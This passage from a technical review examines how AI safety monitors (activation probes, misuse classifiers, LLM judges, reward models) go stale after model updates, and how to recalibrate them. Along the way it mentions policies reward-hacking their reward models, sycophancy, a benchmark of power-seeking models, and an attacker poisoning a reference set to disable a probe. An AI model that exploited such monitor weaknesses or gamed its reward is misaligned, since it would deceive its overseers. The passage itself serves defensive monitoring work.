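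Duan tested it by leaving out one group of results at a time, training on the rest and predicting the missing group. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The simple baseline predicted the average change for the most similar group in the training data.

| Group left out | Simple baseline | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
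| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One type of probe | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

In practice, the predictor helps a developer decide which probes to retest first. If the developer could recheck only 30% of them, following the predictor would catch up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives Duan compared. The improvement was smallest for a model missing from the training data. Because the experiment included only two models, it provides little evidence about how well the method would work on a third.

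Duan presents the predictor as a way to prioritise tests, not to replace them. The predictor estimates losses in AUROC, but the public updates that Shire and Kim tested mainly changed error rates at the threshold. A deployer could use it to choose which probes to retest for ranking, but should still rescore the stored harmless prompts with every probe, since that takes little compute. Using the predictor also requires knowing what kind of update is coming, which a company using someone else's model may not know.

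### Warning signs for reward models

For reward models, most proposed warning signs concern reward hacking during training. One is a growing gap between the reward model's scores and those of a second reward model not used in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this gap as a measure of how far a policy has exploited quirks of its reward model. Suppose both models give a policy's answers an average score of 0.6 at the start. If the first model's average later rises to 0.9 while the second's stays at 0.6, the policy has probably learned to score higher on the first model without giving better answers. If both averages rise, the policy may have improved, or it may be exploiting a weakness that the two models share.

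The same survey suggests training several reward models and treating their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* adds other signs to track, including changes in the distribution of scores or in how many answers the reward model rejects, and high rewards that independent tests don't support. It cites an experiment in which scores varied much more on unfamiliar arithmetic problems than on data like the reward model's training data.

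A developer can look for some of these signs before reinforcement learning starts, by scoring the new policy's answers and comparing the scores with the old policy's. This is the most relevant time to check for a mismatch caused by synthetic training data. Reward variance also needs no labels, and Razin and colleagues' results suggest that very low variance predicts slow training. But a difference between the two policies' scores could also mean the new policy writes better answers, so the developer would still need preference labels to interpret it.

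*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes examining the policy's internals. In one of its examples, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The policy's activations differed clearly between answers that exploited the reward model and ordinary ones. Activations could therefore give an earlier warning than the text alone. But the evidence comes from comparisons within a given policy, so a detector built on those activations could also become stale after the policy is retrained.

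## Which recalibration methods have been proposed, and what does each restore?

The proposed methods for recalibrating an outdated tool range from changing one number, which requires no new labels, to having people label hundreds of new outputs. The table lists them roughly from least to most work.

| Method | What it needs | What it can restore | What it can leave wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Known harmless examples | False-positive rate | Ranking, and the share of harm caught |
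| Map new activations onto old ones | Unlabelled prompts and both models | A probe's ranking | False-positive rate |
| Carry a probe over to a different model | Unlabelled text and both models | Much of the ranking | Error rates, and probes for the model's own behaviour |
| Refit a probe on the old labelled text | The original text and labels | Ranking on familiar kinds of case | New kinds of case |
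| Reweight old examples | Unlabelled new data | Estimates and thresholds for a changed mix | Kinds of case missing from the old data |
| Correct a judge with human labels | A random labelled sample | An estimate of how common harm is | Individual decisions |
| Add a correcting layer | Labels and the classifier's activations | Many wrong decisions | Errors that those activations don't reveal |
| Refit on fresh outputs | New labels | Ranking on current cases | Kinds of case nobody labelled |

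The experiments on these methods used ordinary updates of open models, transfers between models, or changes in the inputs. None varied the share of synthetic data in a model's training data.

### Re-setting the threshold

A deployer can reset a probe's threshold by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model, scoring them with the unchanged probe and sorting the scores. With 1,000 prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the tenth-highest score becomes the new threshold. The deployer needs the prompts because their old scores don't apply to the updated model.

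Shire and Kim tried re-setting the threshold this way in the nine tests that started from base models. Averaged over many reshuffles, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.02 times the target with stored prompts and 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh prompts from the same source. The rate after a single re-set can be further from the target. For example, if the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the true rate has a 95% chance of falling between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

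Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the old true-positive rate. After Mistral-7B went from its base to its chat version, the probe with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6%. On a second dataset, the rate fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven tests, it stayed close to its old value or rose.

The method also depends on having the right harmless examples. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. Setting the thresholds on LMSYS-Chat-1M instead removed the extra flags but let more through. For one monitor, leaks rose from 162 to 270 among 344 test requests. *The Base Case*, the anonymous study of probes across post-training, likewise found that resetting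 the threshold restores the false-positive rate only if the harmless inputs come from the population the threshold was validated on.

An attacker who can add to the reference set can disable the probe. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 harmless prompts with the harmful prompts that scored highest. Those ten ranked at the top of the set, which raised the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe then caught only 0.6 to 1.7% of harmful prompts. A few mislabelled items could accidentally do some of the same damage.

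Recalibrating on live traffic avoids the need for a stored set. Shire and Kim tested a method called quantile transfer, which keeps the share of traffic flagged the same before and after the update. When harmful prompts stayed at 1% of traffic, false-positive rates were 0.98 to 1.09 times the target. When harmful prompts rose to 5%, the probe caught only 20.5 to 32.0% of them. The fixed flagging rate explains most of this low detection rate. A probe that catches 40% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones flags about 1.4% of traffic when 1% is harmful. If it still flags 1.4% when 5% is harmful, it can catch at most 28% of the harmful prompts. The method therefore makes the probe less sensitive when attacks increase.

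To reset an output classifier's threshold, a deployer needs answers from the current model and must check that they are harmless. Reward models usually have no threshold, and repairing them generally takes new preference labels on the policy's own answers.

### Mapping new activations onto old ones

If retraining has turned the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, no threshold can restore the ranking. Activation realignment instead translates the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates, so that the old probe can read them. The deployer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and finds the matrix A that minimises

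sum over prompts of |A·x_new − x_old|².

The score then becomes w·(A·x_new) + b, with the probe's weights w and bias b unchanged. For example, suppose retraining swaps two entries, so that a prompt's activations change from (2, 1) to (1, 2). A probe that uses only the first entry would score the prompt 1 instead of 2. If A swaps the entries back, the score returns to 2.

Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer. Of 216 probes tested, 111 had become stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised it above 0.70. This standard is fairly lenient, but many repairs far exceeded it. Probes for private data had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC, and realignment brought them back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted on deliberately mismatched pairs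 of prompts made the probes worse, so the gains came from the real correspondence between the two models.

Duan planned to try more demanding repairs, including adding a small number of new labels, wherever realignment failed. Realignment did not fail in any of the 111 cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about when new labels become necessary.

Good ranking doesn't guarantee the right error rate. Shire and Kim applied realignment to 27 cases, in three groups of nine, and kept the old thresholds. With a ridge map, which penalises large entries in A, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a Procrustes map, which allows only rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13. The frozen probes had already ranked prompts well before realignment, so judged by AUROC they needed no repair.

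The penalty in a ridge map may explain part of the difference, because it tends to pull activations towards their average. Suppose harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the map shrinks the standard deviation to 0.8, the same threshold is 2.9 standard deviations above the mean and flags only about 0.2%. The scores stay in the same order, but the probe misses more harmful cases at that threshold.

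A deployer can fix this by setting the threshold again after realignment, using the same stored harmless prompts. They should also compare the repaired probe with the frozen one. According to Shire and Kim, *Fighting the Drift* found that realignment closed much of the gap between frozen and refitted probes across post-training, but sometimes made a probe worse than the frozen one.

A less demanding correction rescales each activation separately, using its mean and standard deviation in the new model. Shire and Kim found that it gave 1.01 to 1.71 times the target rate when these statistics came from the probe's training prompts, half of which were harmful. When they came from traffic that was 99% harmless, it gave about 5 to 24 times the target. The probe was trained with zero as the midpoint between harmful and harmless prompts. If the new mean comes almost entirely from harmless prompts,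 ordinary requests end up near that midpoint and many cross the threshold.

### Carrying a probe to a different model

When a developer replaces the model with a larger one, the new activations may have a different number of entries, and the old probe can't read them at all. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each example by its distances to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. The distance between activations u and v is the angle between them:

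s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|)).

With 300 anchors, every example becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. To avoid choosing a layer, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one list before measuring the angles. Moving the probe to a new model then takes one pass of that model over the anchors and no labels.

Anchored probes could also help with ordinary retraining, because their inputs depend on the angles between activations, which stay the same if an update rotates all the activations together. The angles do change if an update adds the same vector to every activation. In tests on two Qwen models fine-tuned on refusal data, anchored probes lost less performance than standard ones.

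Averaged within each type of task, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. In one safety test, the probe had to predict whether another classifier would label the model's answers to BeaverTails prompts unsafe. A probe trained on the same model had an AUROC of 0.949, and the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.864. Losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos measured the share of cases caught at a 10% false-positive rate.

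Some transfers failed outright. A transferred probe that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem had an AUROC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained directly on that model reached about 0.785. The new model encoded the information, but the transferred probe's rule didn't fit it. A deployer without labels for the new model would have no direct way to notice the failure.

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) got better results with a single rotation fitted on 600 ordinary sentences. They tested 30 transfers among six models from four families. Their best probe, also the simplest, uses the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous, its AUROC was 0.97 after transfer, compared with 0.98 for the same kind of probe trained on the new model. With thresholds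 set to flag 5% of safe prompts, the transferred probe caught 81.1% of the unsafe ones and the new model's own probe caught 86.0%. In their version of the same test, the anchored method caught at most 40.6%.

More flexible maps did worse, even though they reproduced the new sentences' activations more accurately. A ridge map reduced its error on ordinary text by shrinking the directions that vary least in that text about seven times as much as the main ones. Those low-variance directions can contain part of the signal that a probe needs, so a close fit on ordinary text is a poor reason to trust a transferred probe.

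Thresholds need as much care after a probe is transferred as before. When Alpman and Altun set a 5% threshold using harmless prompts from another dataset, the transferred probe flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. A probe trained on the new model flagged 27%, so most of the problem came from the choice of prompts, not the transfer.

Probes for the model's own behaviour are harder to transfer. For sycophancy, the simple probe trained on the new model had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 after transfer. On prompts that pushed against the correct answer, nearly all of the loss arose because the two models gave in to the user on different prompts. Mapping activations from one model to the other cannot fix this, because the correct label for the same prompt can differ between models. Synthetic training can create such differences because it can change how often a model refuses or agrees,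 as well as how it writes.

### Refitting on the old labelled text

If the original labelled text still exists, Alpman and Altun recommend training a new probe on the new model. The deployer runs the text through the new model, collects the activations and fits the probe to them using the old labels. This takes computing time but no new labelling, as long as the labels describe the text and not the old model's behaviour.

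The comparison with small labelled sets supports their advice. A transferred probe did no better than one trained on four labelled examples on XSTest, 19 on a set of conversations, 21 on questions about truthfulness and 57 on maths problems. Transfer is therefore mainly useful when the original text is gone, or when privacy rules or a supplier prevent access to it.

Duan's refitted probes recovered almost all of the AUROC lost through retraining. But a refitted probe produces scores on a new scale, so the deployer also has to set a new threshold. And if the old text contains only short questions, refitting won't fit the probe to an agent's forty-command sessions.

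### Reweighting old examples

Importance weighting tries to make an old labelled set stand in for new data. Each old example gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which is how common such an input is now, divided by how common it was before. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) states the assumption behind the method: the inputs may change, but the correct label for a given input must stay the same.

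Suppose 950 of 1,000 old requests are short and 50 are long, while new traffic is half short and half long. Each short request gets a weight of about 0.53 and each long one a weight of 10. The weighted set now has the right mix, but half of the result depends on 50 examples. A common measure of how much information is left is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

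which here is about 190. The deployer has 1,000 labels, but the estimate is about as uncertain as one from 190.

If half of the new traffic is long requests and the old set has none, p_old is zero for that half and the weight is undefined. In practice the calculation ignores that half. A classifier that is 95% accurate on short requests still gets an estimate of 95%, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%, depending on how it performs on long requests. Capping large weights doesn't help, because there are no old examples of long requests to weight.

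Text from a model trained on synthetic data could easily be so distinctive that it hardly overlaps with a human-era validation set. The weights used for recalibration would then carry almost no information, which is why the label-free adaptation step did not improve three of four misuse classifiers.

Where the old and new data do overlap, the method can work well. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested it on models that predict a robot's movements, using prediction ranges meant to contain the true outcome. Under the strongest shift, 90.9% of the ranges contained the true outcome with estimated weights, 35.9 percentage points more than without weights. The ranges became wider as the effective sample size fell. The shift was artificial and the overlap was good by design, so this result is close to a best case.

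*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that full weighting can be unstable in small samples. One compromise raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, weights of 0.53 and 10 become about 0.73 and 3.2. This corrects less of the shift but relies less on a few examples. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, uses a simpler version. It weights old examples by how much more common each app has become, limits how large or small a weight can be, and sets the threshold on the weighted examples. The paper doesn't claim that this keeps the exact guarantee that holds when nothing has changed.

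### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Sometimes a developer needs to know how often a model causes harm, and not which transcripts are harmful. A language-model judge can read 100,000 transcripts cheaply, but its errors bias the result. Prediction-powered inference corrects this bias with a small random sample that people have also labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

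estimate = judge's rate on all transcripts − average of (judge's label − human label) on the sample.

Suppose the judge marks 4% of the 100,000 transcripts as harmful. In a random sample of 1,000, it marks 40 and people mark 50. The judge's rate in the sample is 1 percentage point too low, so the corrected estimate is 4% + 1% = 5%.

How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with people. If it missed 15 of the 50 harmful transcripts and wrongly flagged 5 harmless ones, the 95% interval would be about 5% ± 0.9 points, compared with about ± 1.4 points from the 1,000 human labels alone. Without the judge, a developer would need around 2,300 human labels to get an interval of ± 0.9 points.

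*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that, with very few human labels, the correction can be less accurate than using those labels alone, and sets a minimum of 15. That is far too few for rare harms. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 15 will almost certainly contain none, and the deployer will learn nothing about the harmful transcripts that the judge misses.

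The human labels also have to come from the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines an older correction that looks easier to reuse, because it needs only the judge's two error rates:

true share = (judge's rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

Suppose the judge caught 80% of harmful answers from last year's model, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If it now flags 4% of a new model's answers, the formula estimates that 3.8% are harmful. But if the new model's style has cut the judge's true-positive rate to 50%, the correct figure is 6.1%, so the estimate based on the old calibration leaves out more than a third of the harmful answers.

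Fiedler found differences of this size when two judges graded answers to exam questions. The gap between a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a gap of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same calibration for two models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The models differed in many respects, so the study doesn't show why the judge's errors changed. It is still some of the clearest evidence that a judge checked on one model may need rechecking on another.

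*SysAdmin* (2026), which tests whether models seek power they don't need, shows how hard it can be to estimate a judge's error rates when the behaviour is rare. The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 runs. The researchers checked all 51 and, at first, a sample of 51 from the 2,749 it had passed. Even if none of the sampled runs showed power-seeking, the judge could have missed as many as 157 power-seeking runs at 95% confidence, about three times as many as it flagged.

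### Correcting a classifier's verdicts

Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV; Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) leaves a misuse classifier unchanged and adds a small layer that predicts when the classifier's verdict is wrong. It uses two probes fit on the classifier's activations. One checks items the classifier called safe for missed harm, and the other checks items it called unsafe for false alarms.

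If Llama Guard passes an answer and the first probe estimates a 35% chance that this verdict is right, RCV reverses the verdict because the chance is below one half. The probes need training examples labelled under the deployer's own rules, so RCV can also adapt a classifier to a policy it wasn't trained on. Using two probes instead of one improved agreement with the deployer's labels in all 60 comparisons.

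RCV raised this agreement for all three classifiers on both datasets. For Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, it rose from 86.4% to 92.6%. RCV caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had missed, but in three of the six classifier-dataset combinations it also blocked more harmless items. A language model supplied the labels, which matched human annotators' labels fairly closely. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against human labels instead, agreement improved in only four of the six combinations.

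The same probes provide a drift alarm. When it goes off, the deployer labels 300 fresh items, refits the probes, and checks them on another 300. The repair passes if, compared with before the drift, the share of harmful items caught is at most 5 percentage points lower and the share of harmless items blocked is at most 5 points higher. If it fails, the deployer can label more items, up to 1,200 for refitting. If that also fails, the deployer fine-tunes the classifier itself as a last resort.

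Sandoval and Topcu ran this process 100 times, each time adding a category of harm that the probes hadn't seen. The repair passed in 79 cases, with a median of 600 labels. Using all the available data raised the number of passes to 87. The other 13 cases failed regardless of the number of labels, probably because the classifier's activations didn't contain the necessary information.

Refitting increased the share of harm caught on held-out items in only 44 of the 79 successes, and the median change across all 79 was 1.4 points. Many of these systems were probably already close to the standard when the alarm went off.

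Fine-tuning helped in the one failed case where the researchers tried it. After fine-tuning on 480 labelled items, the classifier caught on average 6.3 percentage points more of the harmful items. But in four of five training runs it blocked too many harmless items until the researchers refitted the probes on top of it. A deployer who retrains a classifier should therefore expect to refit its probes too.

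RCV has one advantage for a model trained on synthetic data. Its probes read the classifier's activations, not the watched model's, so retraining the watched model can affect the probes only through the text it writes. However, Sandoval and Topcu tested drift from new categories of harm in recorded data, not changes caused by retraining the watched model, and they tested repairs on only one classifier.

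### Which outputs to label

When the new model produces kinds of output missing from the old data, someone has to label current outputs. Developers can also have a model generate new examples from written rules, as Anthropic does for its classifiers, but they still need some real cases to check the result.

A random sample is the safest choice for measuring error rates, but it wastes labels when harm is rare. The alternative is to sample flagged and unflagged outputs separately and weight the results. Suppose a tool flags 2,000 of 100,000 outputs, and people label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged ones. Each labelled flagged output stands for 4 outputs, and each labelled unflagged output stands for 196. If 400 of the labelled flagged outputs and 2 of the labelled unflagged ones are harmful, the tool made an estimated 1,600 correct flags and 392 misses, so its true-positive rate is 1,600 / 1,992,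 or about 80%.

Finding 3 misses instead of 2 would lower that estimate to 73%, and finding 1 would raise it to 89%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, so the deployer should label fewer flagged outputs and more unflagged ones, even though reviewers will find almost everything they read harmless.

One way to improve a tool is to label the items with scores near the threshold, where its confidence seems lowest. This finds borderline cases but can overlook confident mistakes. Sandoval and Topcu compared their probes, which used full activations, with a version that used only the classifier's score. The full-activation probes caught more of the harm that the classifier missed in all 12 comparisons, by 9 to 49 percentage points, because many of the missed items had confident "safe" scores. Labelling some items from each kind of output also helps, since Checkervarty's probes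 improved with only a few examples of a new kind.

Deployers shouldn't evaluate a tool on the labels chosen to improve it, unless they know how likely each item was to be chosen and weight it accordingly. A set full of difficult cases would make the tool look worse than it is on ordinary traffic, and testing on the items used for refitting would make it look better.

### Revalidation at each release

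Sahoo and colleagues recommend treating a safety classifier as specific to one version of a model, retraining it at every update and keeping its labelled test set current. Their evidence is simulated, but studies of real updates lead to similar advice. Duan recommends revalidating probes by default after any fine-tuning and doing quick spot checks after quantisation. Shire and Kim recommend remeasuring the false-positive rate after every update, at the threshold in use.

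The second rule is safer, because a probe can still rank inputs well when its threshold no longer works. The rule should also cover changes outside the weights, such as the default system text that arrived with Llama 3.1's new weights. That update more than doubled the false-positive rate when the probe averaged over the user's message, but cut it by more than half when the probe read only the last token. A record of a threshold should therefore include the model version, the prompt format, how the probe reads activations, and the harmless examples used to set the threshold.

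Some developers already build recalibration into their releases. Shire and Kim describe Berlin's (2026) method for security detectors, which refits the relation between scores and false-positive rates for each new version, so customers can keep the same threshold and get the same false-positive rate. Anthropic has also changed its classifiers along with the models they guard.

Before releasing a new model, a deployer can start with quick checks, running the stored harmless prompts through it to re-set the threshold and then using old labelled attacks to see how much harm the tool still catches. If the tool's ranking has become worse, the next step is to refit it on the old text. Fresh outputs usually arrive only once the model is in use, at least in a limited trial, so until then the deployer knows how well the tool performs on old cases but not on new ones. Lowering the threshold in the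 meantime would reduce the risk of missed harm but cause more false alarms.

The test set has to change as well, but replacing all of it would make releases impossible to compare. A developer could keep half of the items and draw the other half from the current model's outputs. Suppose a probe caught 90% of harmful cases before an update. If it now catches 90% of the retained cases but 70% of the new ones, the new cases are harder for it, and the developer should label more of them. If it catches 70% of both, retraining the model has probably made the probe less accurate on familiar cases too, and refitting the probe on the old text may recover much of the loss.
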